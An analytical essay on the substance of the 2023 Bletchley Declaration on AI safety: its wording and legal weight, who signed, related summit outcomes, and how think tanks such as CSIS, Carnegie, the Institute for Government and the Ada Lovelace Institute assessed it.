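# How think tanks judged the substance of the Bletchley Declaration

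## What the Declaration says and what it requires

The Bletchley Declaration is a short political statement about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to it on 1 November 2023, the first day of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. It creates no legal duties. Think tanks in Britain and the United States have disagreed about its value.

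The British government, then under Rishi Sunak, convened the summit to settle next steps for the safe development of the most capable AI systems. About 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society attended, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The summit was held in 2023 because participants expected considerably more powerful models in 2024 and saw "a narrow window" for acting before then. Britain had published five objectives in September, and the Declaration mainly serves the first two: a shared understanding of the risks, and a process for continuing to work on them internationally.

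### The text

The British government published the Declaration as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). SiliconANGLE's *28 countries sign Bletchley Declaration on AI safety* (2023) put its length at about 1,300 words. The first three paragraphs discuss AI in general, starting with its promise for health, education and development and then turning to familiar concerns such as bias and privacy. The fourth paragraph introduces frontier AI.

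The Declaration defines "frontier" AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", plus some narrow systems whose capabilities could cause harm. The definition sets no threshold for computing power or test scores, and "today's" is ambiguous. If it means November 2023, many ordinary models have since met the definition. If it changes with the state of the art, a model stops being "frontier" once a better one appears, though it is no less dangerous than before. The signatories appointed nobody to decide which meaning applies.

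In the Declaration's best-known sentence, which is in the same paragraph, the signatories see "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" in the most significant capabilities of these models. They think harm could come from people misusing a system, or from a system escaping control because its behaviour departs from what humans intended. They worry most about cybersecurity and biotechnology, along with disinformation, which frontier systems may amplify. They add that these capabilities are hard to predict because nobody fully understands them.

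The signatories, none of which is a company, affirm that developers of frontier AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for the safety of their systems, to be met through testing, evaluations and "other appropriate measures". They also encourage "all relevant actors" to be open about how they plan to measure, monitor and reduce harmful capabilities.

The Declaration then sets out an agenda with two parts. The scientific part is to identify risks of shared concern, build a common evidence base, and keep it current as capabilities grow. In the policy part, countries build their "respective" risk-based policies, with no common policy and no plan to write one. Each country's policies should include more transparency from developers, ways of evaluating models, tools for safety testing, and expertise inside government.

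The verbs show how much the governments were prepared to promise. They "affirm" five times and "reaffirm" once, always to state a belief or a principle. They "encourage" once. They "resolve" four times, and those are the nearest thing in the text to promises:

- to work together, through existing international bodies, towards safe AI
- to intensify and sustain their cooperation on frontier risks
- to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety
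- to sustain a global dialogue and continue that research

All four concern cooperation, research or discussion, not what governments will require companies to do. The word "must" appears only once, in the statement that safety must "be considered" throughout a system's life. The only date is in the last sentence, where the signatories "look forward to meeting again in 2024".

Qualifiers loosen the Declaration's commitments further. "As appropriate" appears three times and "where appropriate" twice, and two passages defer to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". Their placement matters as much as their number. The signatories resolve to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks, which commits them to identifying and understanding those risks but leaves action to each government's judgement.

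### Obligation, precision and delegation

The term "non-binding" covers both detailed accords and communiqués issued after a dinner. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) sorts international agreements more finely, using three measures that scholars of international relations have used since. Obligation is whether the rule legally binds the parties. Precision is how unambiguously the rule defines the conduct it requires or forbids. Delegation is whether third parties have authority to interpret, apply or enforce it. Each is a matter of degree and can vary independently of the others. None measures how ambitious the content is. A declaration could have the same wording as a treaty and still be a very different legal instrument.

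The Bletchley Declaration fits the International Law Commission's working definition of a non-legally binding international agreement, though it has no clause saying that it is non-binding. The Commission, the UN body of jurists that works on codifying international law, is drafting guidance on such texts. Fife (2026), reporting for the Commission's drafting committee in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, gives the working definition as a written agreement that "as such does not create any rights or obligations" under international law. Some non-binding documents state their status explicitly, such as the 1992 principles on forests, which states titled a "Non-Legally Binding Authoritative Statement". Under the committee's draft, when a text has no such statement, readers infer the participants' intention from all the evidence together.

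The Declaration is worded as a non-binding text. DFAT's *Guidance Note*, the Australian foreign ministry's advice to its own drafters, replaces the treaty words "shall" and "party" with "will" and "participant" in non-binding texts, and a table of British practice on the Council of Europe website has the same pairs. The Bletchley text has no "shall", no parties, and no provision for ratification or entry into force. On the six-step scale of obligation that Abbott and colleagues drew up, it belongs on the second-lowest step, which covers recommendations and other norms from bodies that have no power to make law. The lowest step is for texts that explicitly disclaim legal obligation.

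Because the Declaration is not legally binding, no signatory can bring a legal claim against another under it, though signatories can still criticise each other and apply political pressure. The British government also did not need to put the text before Parliament, because the statute on ratifying treaties does not cover arrangements without legal force. Ministers gave this explanation for two other political declarations in an answer reproduced on Parallel Parliament.

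Most of the Declaration's provisions are at the lowest level of the precision scale, meaning they are so general that nobody can determine whether a government is complying with them. For example, it would be hard to show that a government had failed to "intensify" its cooperation or had given a research network too little support. The 2024 meeting is an exception, because anyone can check whether it took place.

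A non-binding text can be much more specific than the Bletchley Declaration. The United States promoted a separate declaration on military AI, also without legal force. The Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* describes that declaration as calling for auditable systems, explicit and well-defined uses, senior-level review of high-consequence applications, and the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. An outsider could at least ask a defence ministry whether it does these things.

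**Delegation.** The signatories created no secretariat, monitor or complaints procedure. The research network would supply evidence to governments but have no authority to judge them. The only other provision is the prospect of further summits, which would be a "forum for negotiations", the lowest level on the scale for rule-making.

The table sets the Declaration beside agreements that Abbott and colleagues coded themselves; the last row applies their method to Bletchley.

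| Agreement | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Trade Organization rules on intellectual property | High | High | High |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer (1987) | High | High | Low |
| Helsinki Final Act on European security (1975) | Low | High | Low |
| Group of 7 | Low | Low | Low |
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | Low | Low | Low |

So the Declaration most closely resembles the Group of 7, a group of rich democracies whose leaders meet every year and issue statements. This comparison describes the kind of arrangement it is and doesn't imply that it failed. Abbott and colleagues did not treat more law as inherently better, and they pointed to weak texts that later became stronger. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights was openly aspirational, but a binding covenant on civil and political rights followed. Chatham House's *Influence of soft law grows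 in international governance* (2021) similarly argued that non-binding principles can become law if states come to treat them as obligations, though they can also remain non-binding.

### An untested model

It is unclear which sentence of the Declaration, if any, a signatory would break by letting a company release a frontier model that nobody had tested for dangerous capabilities. Such a release is plausible. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found binding law on general-purpose AI in only ten of its twenty cases, and India, a signatory, had a single binding provision.

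A government could approve a frontier model without acting on its risks and still comply with the Declaration. The "particularly strong responsibility" for safety rests on the developer, and the government only affirms that it exists. The passage on transparency asks governments to encourage it, which they could do with a press release. Safety "must be considered", but a minister could consider it and still approve the model. Governments promised to act on frontier risks "as appropriate", which lets each government decide that no action is appropriate.

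The second half of the agenda comes closest to a requirement. The signatories said they would focus on building policies "to ensure safety in light of such risks", including testing tools. A government with no policy at all several years later would plainly have neglected this. But the item has no deadline, a voluntary code might count as a policy, and the same sentence accepts that national approaches may differ. The Declaration also doesn't make testing a condition of release. The government would therefore not have breached the text, though other signatories could quote parts of it in criticism.

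A government would contradict the Declaration outright if it declared frontier AI harmless and withdrew from every international discussion of it. Signing limited what governments could consistently say about the risks but placed almost no limits on what they could permit.

The UK government recorded a suggestion made at Bletchley that, in certain circumstances, developers should have to prove a model safe before deploying it, and that the model should otherwise be presumed dangerous. Such a rule would have covered the untested model. Several participants also thought that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal footing. Attendees left both ideas for later meetings.

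### Who joined

The official list consists of 28 countries and the European Union. It includes both the United States and China, as well as India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024, bringing the total to 29 countries plus the EU. In *NZ Joins UK Initiative For AI Safety*, New Zealand's technology minister, Collins, presented the decision as a companion to a ministerial statement on AI safety that the country had signed in May at the summit after Bletchley, in Seoul.

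Other totals are common, partly because the British government was inconsistent. Its press release, *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), opened by announcing 28 countries "including the US, EU and China", but a few lines later it referred to 28 countries "as well as the EU". A footnote to the Declaration adds to the confusion because it says "countries" can include international organisations. The Australian minister, Husic, correctly wrote in *Australia signs the Bletchley Declaration at AI Safety Summit* that Australia had signed alongside "the EU and 27 countries", but anyone who repeats that figure without adding Australia will be one short. O'Keeffe (2023), in *The Bletchley Declaration*, gave 27 countries including the EU, which is two short.

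### The summit's other results

People often credit the Declaration with results that came out of the same two days but were separate from it. This is an easy mistake to make. As *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out, summits give governments a "hook" for their own announcements, and the White House issued its executive order on AI just before Bletchley. Three results matter most for judging the Declaration, and each had different backers.

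The first is a plan for safety testing, the most practical agreement of the summit's second day, which a smaller group reached on 2 November. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United States and the United Kingdom. The companies were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. China, whose signature on the Declaration had attracted the most notice on the first day, did not take part, and neither did any Chinese company.

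This statement is more specific than the Declaration. It provides for tests of potentially harmful capabilities before and after deployment, and for governments to share the results where they safely can. Its commitments are still soft, since governments "plan", "depending on their circumstances", to invest in testing, and recognise an "increasing role" in seeing that outside evaluations happen. Ministers described it more firmly in the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), reporting a "joint agreement" for frontier models to be tested before and after release. The government in the example above would have more to explain if it had backed the testing statement, but it would not have broken any law in that case either.

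The second result is the AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. Sunak had announced the British one the week before the summit, so the Declaration cannot have caused it. Its first task was to have an evaluation process ready for the models due in 2024, and it started with £100 million, according to a government release carried in India Education Diary's *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes*. The United States set up its own institute, which the British chair's summary already mentioned as a partner. The Declaration mentions neither institute, and the closest it comes is the agenda item on "relevant public sector capability". When Britain and Canada later agreed that their institutes would work together, the Government of Canada's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK* described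 the partnership as building on the Declaration.

The third is a scientific report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. Britain commissioned it and chose Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, to chair the writing group, with an advisory panel of representatives from the participating countries. The report is more closely connected to the Declaration than the institutes are, since it carries out the first half of the agenda almost exactly, but it too came from a separate decision, on 2 November. All the countries at the summit, including China, welcomed it. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) recounts that a draft was ready for the Seoul summit six months later.

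## Assessments that stressed diplomatic success

Three of the warmest assessments of the Bletchley summit came from Matthew Gill at the Institute for Government, a London think tank that studies how British government works; Michael Frank at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. All three were judging the whole summit, not just the Declaration. Gill gave the Declaration very little credit, Frank gave it a good deal, and Cuéllar didn't mention it by name.

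### Gill: better than expected

The week after the summit, Gill argued in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off* that the prime minister had achieved his aims, "albeit narrow ones". The summit could easily have gone worse, since the government had arranged it quickly, important guests confirmed late, and the United States had been asserting itself in the run-up. But Kamala Harris, Ursula von der Leyen and the heads of several leading AI companies came, and the row over inviting China did Sunak little damage. Gill even counted the television coverage, which dwelt on driverless cars and possible cancer cures, as a win. Sunak had said beforehand that the "overarching risk" was a loss of trust in AI, which a summit could address without making any AI system safer.

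Gill's most favourable phrase, "the upper end of plausible outcomes", refers to a package of five announcements:

- a multilateral agreement on testing AI models
- a permanent British AI safety institute
- an international panel to advise on frontier risk
- a "State of the Science" report, which the panel would support
- a series of further summits

The Declaration isn't on the list. Gill wrote that the concrete announcements came "mixed in with the warm words" of the Declaration, which makes it sound less substantial than the announcements. Only the last item on the list, the further summits, has a direct counterpart in the Declaration.

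The list is also a little generous. It counts the panel and the report separately, though they are one project. Gill also described developers as agreeing to submit their models for testing, but according to the UK government's statement, they only "recognised the importance" of working with governments on testing. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, did welcome an agreement by the companies to deepen Britain's "privileged access" to their models, but gave no details of what they would hand over or when.

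Despite its headline, Gill's piece is the least enthusiastic of the three assessments. "Upper end of plausible" is a judgment relative to expectations, so it could describe a meeting that changed very little if people had expected even less. Gill seems to have known this, because much of the piece is about how little the success might matter. Gill wrote that other governments had "humoured as much as embraced" Britain's hopes of global leadership and might not do so again. South Korea and France would host the next summits. The United States and the EU could soon turn voluntary arrangements into regulation, and Gill thought Britain had little chance of leading any regime that included both the United States and China. Gill also suspected that geopolitics was "perhaps a sideshow", since technical and commercial forces drive AI and governments were "still playing catch-up".

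### Frank: a common language

In CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, Frank called the summit "a substantive contribution to the development of global AI governance", partly because of which countries attended. Governments already discussed AI in the G7, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the Global Partnership on AI, but those bodies either concentrated on other aspects of AI or consisted of advanced economies. Frank counted nine countries at Bletchley that belonged to none of them: China, Indonesia, Kenya, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates. All nine signed the Declaration, making up almost a third of its 28 countries, so their inclusion was a diplomatic gain for the Declaration itself.

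CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2* covers the Declaration's text. Frank described the Declaration as the summit's "primary output" and "a statement of intent for global AI safety governance", and drew five principles from it. The table lists them beside the wording in the UK government's published version.

| Frank's principle | What the signatories wrote |
|---|---|
| Ensure human-centric, trustworthy and responsible AI | They "resolve to work together" towards it |
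| Adopt regulatory frameworks that balance risks with benefits | Countries "should consider the importance of" a proportionate approach |
| Collaborate to help spread AI in developing countries | They "welcome" policies that "could help" those countries build capacity |
| Call on frontier developers to commit to testing, evaluations, transparency and accountability | Developers have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety; the signatories "encourage" transparency and accountability |
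| Identify safety risks of shared concern | The first item on their agenda, in nearly the same words |

Frank got the Declaration's subjects right but used firmer verbs than the Declaration did for some of them. The signatories did not undertake to adopt any regulatory framework, and they did not ask any company for a commitment. Frank's phrase "statement of intent" describes the Declaration better than the list that follows the phrase.

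Frank's main argument for the Declaration is that China's participation "establishes a common language with which to discuss shared interests". A policymaker involved in several of the international dialogues had told Frank that binding rules were unlikely soon. On this view, the G7's code of conduct for AI developers, published two days before the summit, was a way for like-minded allies to agree on basic principles and vocabulary before bringing in other countries. The British government instead included a rival from the start, so it needed words that both Washington and Beijing could accept.

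Frank wrote that discussion of cybersecurity at Bletchley focused on attacks by criminals and other non-state actors, while many people in Washington who work on AI and cybersecurity worry chiefly about China, which they suspect of stealing from AI labs and spreading disinformation. Frank expected the summit's "congeniality" to give way once that subject came up. The Declaration's signatories do not say whose "intentional misuse" of AI they fear, so American and Chinese officials could both sign it, each with the other's country in mind. Frank was more hopeful about biological weapons, where governments already have a treaty to build on.

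Frank also argued that rules can work without law. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig holds that four forces regulate technology: law, markets, social norms and architecture, or how engineers build the technology. Frank thought architecture did little yet to regulate language models, because developers could not build in protections that no prompt would defeat. Markets had more effect. Earlier chatbots had produced racist and misogynist output that made them useless to customers, and Frank thought ChatGPT led the market partly because it was relatively safe. Norms had "great potential" and often worked much as laws do. Frank's example was UnitedHealth Group, an American health insurer. News reports alleged that it had used algorithms to press staff into ending seriously ill patients' coverage, and the public reaction was so fierce that Frank expected other firms to hesitate before doing the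 same.

Frank did not apply this argument to the Declaration, and it does not fit easily. The norm against cutting off sick people's care to save money is old and widely held, and the public could see who suffered. UnitedHealth also faced legal pressure from a class action. A company that released an untested frontier model would break a much newer norm, and outsiders might never find out.

Like Gill, who thought Britain too small to lead, Frank doubted that Britain's role would last. Frank thought Britain was too close to the United States to be an "independent arbiter", given the two countries' aligned security policies, their research ties and their shared commercial interest in the leading labs. Frank also thought the EU or China might contest the role.

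### Cuéllar: a breakthrough on testing

Cuéllar (2023) made the strongest claim of diplomatic success. In *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, published on 9 November, Cuéllar credited British officials with "a major diplomatic breakthrough". The main evidence was a joint commitment by 28 governments and the leading AI companies to put advanced models through safety tests before release. According to Cuéllar, Britain had persuaded China, Brazil, India and Indonesia to sign it, as well as the United States and the EU.

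That is wrong. The UK government's statement on testing lists ten countries and the EU, but not China, Brazil, India or Indonesia. Sandle, Coulter and colleagues had already reported for Reuters on 2 November that China was not on the list, and the UK government credited the agreement only to "a number of countries" in its summary of the summit. Cuéllar probably confused the statement with the Declaration, which 28 countries signed, including all four.

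Cuéllar also made the commitment sound firmer than it was, as did Frank, who wrote that seven labs had committed to pre-deployment testing at the British institute. The statement names ten companies and records no such promise from any of them. The British government is partly to blame, because its summary said that the participants had "agreed to state-led testing" and Sunak called these soft commitments a "landmark agreement".

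The mistake about who signed matters because much of the praise depends on it. No document from Bletchley combines the Declaration's wide membership with the testing statement's practical content, as a promise by China and India to test models before release would have done.

The practical loss in 2023 was smaller than this suggests. Frank noted that the United States and Britain hosted the vast majority of leading labs, so signatures from Brazil and Indonesia would have added few models to the tests. China's absence was more serious, and has become more so. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) point out in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, confirmed that Chinese frontier systems could compete globally.

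Some of Cuéllar's verdict holds up. Cuéllar ranked the scientific report above the two new safety institutes, and the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) confirms that the report had wide support. Cuéllar also thought that the relationships formed at the summit were arguably as consequential as the commitments. Many of the digital ministers there were the first in their countries to hold such a post, and many attendees had never met. Cuéllar may well be right about the relationships, but nobody could have checked that a week later. The summit was well attended, produced a broad political statement and started a scientific assessment, which is worth something, but "major breakthrough" is too strong a description.

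Cuéllar disclosed that Carnegie staff had worked with the British government behind the scenes. They had argued for an international panel of experts and an international commitment to test models before release, and had helped sketch out an AI institute. Cuéllar praised all three results. Carnegie also had a seat in the closed final session with Sunak, Harris and the heads of the labs. Cuéllar was therefore partly judging Carnegie's own work, though the disclosure is to Cuéllar's credit and insiders often know things that outsiders don't. The error about who backed testing is more surprising from someone so close to the event. Carnegie takes no institutional positions on policy, so the view is formally Cuéllar's alone, but Cuéllar was its president and wrote "we" when describing what it had done.

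The essay also raises three issues that delegates had not settled: what level of capability should make governments treat a model as dangerous, how to handle powerful models that anyone can download, and how to "trust but verify" that countries were behaving as they had agreed. Without a way to verify compliance, even the 28-country testing commitment that Cuéllar described would have rested on trust.

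### What China's signature was worth

Frank and Cuéllar treated China's involvement as an achievement, and Gill treated it as a risk that had proved worthwhile. Sunak told reporters that Britain had got the outcome it wanted, which was for China to attend, engage and sign. In his closing speech, he recalled that some people had opposed inviting China and others had said that Britain would never get an agreement with it: "Both were wrong." China's signature proved the second group wrong, but it did not show that the invitation was wise.

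Forrest and Devlin (2023), in *Liz Truss ‘deeply disturbed’ by Sunak’s invitation to China*, reported a letter in which Truss, Sunak's predecessor, wrote that Beijing saw AI as a means of state control and that "no reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed". Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, thought engaging with China "only makes us look weak". Bob Seely, another Conservative critic of Beijing, broadly welcomed the invitation but saw a risk that China would find out what everyone else was doing and then go its own way.

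Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023), published two days before the summit, gave a qualified defence of inviting China. Chatham House argued that Britain could not hope to lead on AI governance without involving China, a leading AI power with detailed regulations of its own. The invitation still looked contradictory, since Britain had called China an "epoch-defining" challenge, kept Huawei out of its 5G network, and blamed Chinese state-backed hackers for a worldwide attack on Microsoft's email servers. Chatham House recommended patience and caution. Much of the benefit in this argument is to Britain's standing, which China's attendance could improve without reducing any risk from AI.

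Garfinkel and Heim, in *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*, gave reasons for including China that had more to do with safety. They were reporting on an expert workshop held before the summit by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation. Several participants thought the summit might be the only chance to include China, because the G7 and the OECD would leave it out by default. China would be more likely to accept a framework it had helped to create, and its own AI policy might soon become harder to influence. If it never adopted responsible policies, every other country would be at risk, and export controls on chips would probably only delay the problem. Participants also warned that if China attended, other guests might lose enthusiasm, disagreements might multiply, and people might not speak freely in front of Chinese officials.

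Britain dealt with that last problem by holding some sessions only for like-minded countries, so the testing statement had no Chinese backing. This is poor evidence of what China thought about testing, because it is unclear whether China refused to back the statement. Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023) reports that, according to China's science ministry, its vice minister, Wu Zhaohui, attended the second day's ministerial meeting, although Britain had not listed China among the participants. The ministry would not say why China had not agreed to the testing proposal, and a British spokesperson would not comment on individual countries.

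Truss's point about compliance has little force here, because the Declaration requires so little that China could hardly break it. But signing such an undemanding text is also weak evidence of what a government will do. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, made a similar point to Henshall (2023), in *Why China’s Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*. He said that taking part in safety discussions might simply give China more time to develop its own AI. He added that American diplomats often complain that China subordinates shared problems, such as climate change and space debris, to its rivalry with the United States. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative replied that the United States and the Soviet Union had cooperated on nuclear non-proliferation while on bad terms. This is a fair answer to the claim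 that rivals can't cooperate, but it is less relevant to Bletchley because the Non-Proliferation Treaty, unlike the Declaration, created legal duties.

China had already voiced similar concerns. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's memo *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) includes a July 2023 speech in which China's ambassador told the UN Security Council that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". The novelty at Bletchley was that China endorsed such concerns in the same document as the United States, outside the United Nations and two weeks after Washington had tightened its controls on chip exports. *Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024) describes China's participation as "highly uncertain" beforehand and the agreement as "a notable shift" in the direction of US-China relations. The shift had limits even at the summit, where Reuters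 quoted Wu as saying that all countries "have equal rights to develop and use AI". Drexel took similar remarks in Wu's speech as a reference to the chip controls.

The best evidence that including China did some good came later, from Carnegie researchers. Singer (2024), in *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier*, called the invitation "ultimately correct" and noted that Chinese leaders repeatedly praised Bletchley. Singer and colleagues later drew on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language sources. They found that the presence of senior Chinese figures at international events, including Bletchley, had helped make AI safety a legitimate policy concern in China, though one that ranked below economic growth. After the summit, a group of well-connected experts began creating a Chinese counterpart to the British and American safety institutes, and launched it in February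 2025.

This supports inviting China more than it supports the value of its signature, since Singer and colleagues describe the effect of attending. Attendance was also only one factor. Some Chinese scientists had worried about catastrophic risk since the late 2010s, and several prominent ones signed a public statement on extinction risk six months before Bletchley. As of mid-2025, the new Chinese body mainly represented the country abroad and did not appear set up to test models itself. Singer and colleagues thought the government backed it mostly because it wanted to take part in global discussions.

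China's signature has been useful mainly as a reference point. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) cites the Declaration as a record of concerns that both governments have acknowledged, but notes that China's absence from the governments' statement at Seoul in 2024 suggests limits to the consensus. The two governments have since resumed official talks, which they agreed to hold during a summit in Beijing in May 2026, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Any credit due to Bletchley is therefore indirect at best. By September, the two sides had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026).

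## Assessments that stressed missing obligations

Critics of the Bletchley summit made two separate complaints that people often merge: that governments created no enforceable duties, and that they focused on the wrong risks, discussing future frontier models while existing systems were already harming people. A binding treaty on frontier models would not help a job applicant rejected by a biased algorithm, and a voluntary declaration on biased algorithms would be as unenforceable as the one agreed at Bletchley.

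### The civil society communique

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023) contains both complaints. The institute, a London research body that studies how data and AI affect society, published it on 1 November, the day before the summit ended. All twelve signatories were attending the summit. Seven were organisations: the institute itself, the AI Now Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League, the Center for Democracy & Technology, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, RealML and Responsible AI UK. The other five were individual experts: Camille Francois, Alondra Nelson, Chinasa Okolo, Deborah Raji and Marietje Schaake. Okolo worked at Brookings but signed as an individual, so the communique does not represent Brookings' position.

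The signatories wanted governments to enforce the laws that already applied to AI and then fill the gaps with new ones. The new laws would require independent testing at every stage of a system's development and use, give people redress when something went wrong, and let regulators impose sanctions. The signatories wrote that experience favoured "enforceable regulatory mandates, not self-regulatory or voluntary measures". They cited the life sciences, carmaking and aerospace as industries where safety rules had helped innovation.

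They also had three priorities for international work, including any institutes that came out of the summit:

- Researchers should examine AI systems where people actually use them, not only in labs, and should ask whether AI is the right tool for the task at all.
- Companies "cannot be allowed to assign and mark their own homework". Research that informs policy should be independent of industry, and regulators and researchers should set the terms on which evaluators get access.
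- Governments should not wait for more research before requiring transparency and testing, because the existing evidence of harm already justifies both.

The communique doesn't mention the Declaration, so it is a judgment on the summit, not the text. The remark about homework still fits the text well, because the Declaration leaves safety to the developers and doesn't require anyone to check their results. The next day's testing statement gave some governments a role in checking them, but only on the kind of voluntary terms the twelve signatories had just rejected.

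The Centre for Long-Term Resilience is a British think tank that works on extreme risks, including those from AI. Its signature suggests that people could want binding rules, for present harms too, without dismissing the frontier risks.

### Ada before and after Bletchley

Ada's views were much the same before the summit. In *Seizing the 'AI moment'*, Davies and Birtwistle (2023) sorted AI harms into accidents, misuse, supply chain harms (such as poor working conditions) and structural harms (such as concentrated market power). They wanted "AI safety" to cover all four. They thought "frontier" was a poor target for regulation because there was no agreed way to tell which models qualified and the frontier keeps moving. They would judge the summit by whether it led to "tangible change to the ways AI is developed, deployed, and used". They thought voluntary agreements with developers could help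 in the short term if governments quickly made them mandatory, with strong penalties.

By May 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute had become critical of the voluntary agreements. Its *Safety first?* (2024) reported that Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic had promised the UK's AI Safety Institute access to their newest models before release. Citing press reports, it added that three of the four leading developers had not provided it. When the safety institute did get access, it could usually only prompt a model and could not inspect the training data.

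Ada also doubted that such tests could show that a product was safe. Developers can game a benchmark by training a model on the test questions, or by choosing the tests that suit them. Small changes to a product can undo its safety features, so a test of an early version may reveal little about the version the public uses. Testing a general-purpose model in a lab does not show how people will behave with an app that another company builds on it. Ada followed this with a longer study of such tests, *Under the radar?* (2024). In ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute*, Ada's associate director Andrew Strait said that governing AI involves more than evaluating it.

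Ada proposed a law that would let the safety institute and other regulators demand access to models and training data, and block the release of anything that looked too unsafe. It compared the existing system to one in which drug companies set the standards for testing their own drugs and no regulator can refuse approval. Ada's position had hardened since the summit. In 2023 it was willing to accept voluntary agreements as a stopgap, but six months later it thought the stopgap was failing.

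Ada ended up defending the AI Safety Institute's coverage of risks, which it had earlier criticised. In February 2025 the British government renamed the body the AI Security Institute, which would no longer focus on "bias or freedom of speech", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. In *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, Say quoted Birtwistle's objection that the government was leaving "a whole range of harms" without a plan. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, had said in the government's announcement that the institute had concentrated on security from the start. If so, the new name mostly formalised the narrow focus that Ada had criticised in 2023.

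In the same month, the Ada Lovelace Institute criticised the declaration planned for the Paris summit because the agenda lacked the "safety commitments of previous summits". In *Paris AI summit declaration ‘not strong enough’ says Lovelace Institute* (2025), UKTN took this to mean Bletchley in particular. The phrase fits the Seoul summit better, since companies made explicit safety commitments there.

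Ada and its allies have continued to criticise voluntary measures. Amba Kak, co-director of AI Now, dismissed the New Delhi summit's declaration in February 2026 as "another round of generic voluntary promises", Dawn reported. In May, Ada warned that much AI governance still relied on organisations assessing themselves, according to Think Digital Partners' *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance* (2026).

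Britain has still not passed the law that the Ada Lovelace Institute wanted. In 2023 many regulators thought they could manage without one. CSIS quoted Gill Whitehead of Ofcom, the communications regulator, who accepted that legislation might eventually be needed to fill gaps. But she pointed out that Ofcom could already fine companies a share of their turnover, hold senior managers liable and disrupt services. A later parliamentary inquiry was closer to Ada's view. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) described existing law as "patchy and confused", with no single body coordinating the regulators, and called for an AI bill and a new regulator.

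*UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, refused to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" because, he said, copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, thought this overstated the position. Rights holders can sue a developer who trains a model on unlicensed work, but that right is neither a ban on training nor a safety rule.

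### Present harms and future ones

The complaint about focusing on the wrong risks caused more argument at the time. In CSIS's debrief, Frank called it in some ways the summit's "greatest point of contention". In a speech at the US embassy in London on the first day, Kamala Harris asked whether it was not "existential" for an older man to lose his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm. Frank thought this was a polite version of what many sceptics were saying. An open letter to Sunak, which Computer Weekly covered, had complained of biometric surveillance and "discredited predictive policing", and asked for the people most exposed to such harms to be included in the discussions.

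Most of the civil society groups in London were not invited to Bletchley Park, so they met at the British Library instead. The AI Fringe (2023), a separate series of events, also widened the discussion beyond frontier models. The Ada Lovelace Institute attended the summit and helped to edit the Fringe's report.

Frank reported that many in civil society saw the narrow agenda as a sign that powerful companies had co-opted AI safety. This suspicion helps explain why people merge the two complaints, since a company that gets governments to study hypothetical future models may delay rules on the products it already sells. In *After the Summit*, Hawes and Hall (2023) found the suspicion reasonable but gave no direct evidence that companies had shaped the agenda.

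Hawes and Hall still welcomed the summit. They argued that no other forum seemed about to start international work on long-term risks, and that it was not obvious that starting it at Bletchley had held back work on present harms, which other organisations had already begun. This answers the complaint about a focus on the wrong risks, but not the one about missing obligations. They found the exclusion of civil society groups harder to defend.

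The summit did consider present harms. Frank listed the effects of AI on society, including bias and job losses, among the summit's four main subjects. In the Declaration, the governments affirmed "the necessity and urgency" of addressing problems such as bias and privacy. But they left those problems to other forums and wrote an agenda for frontier risks only, so the critics were right about the priorities.

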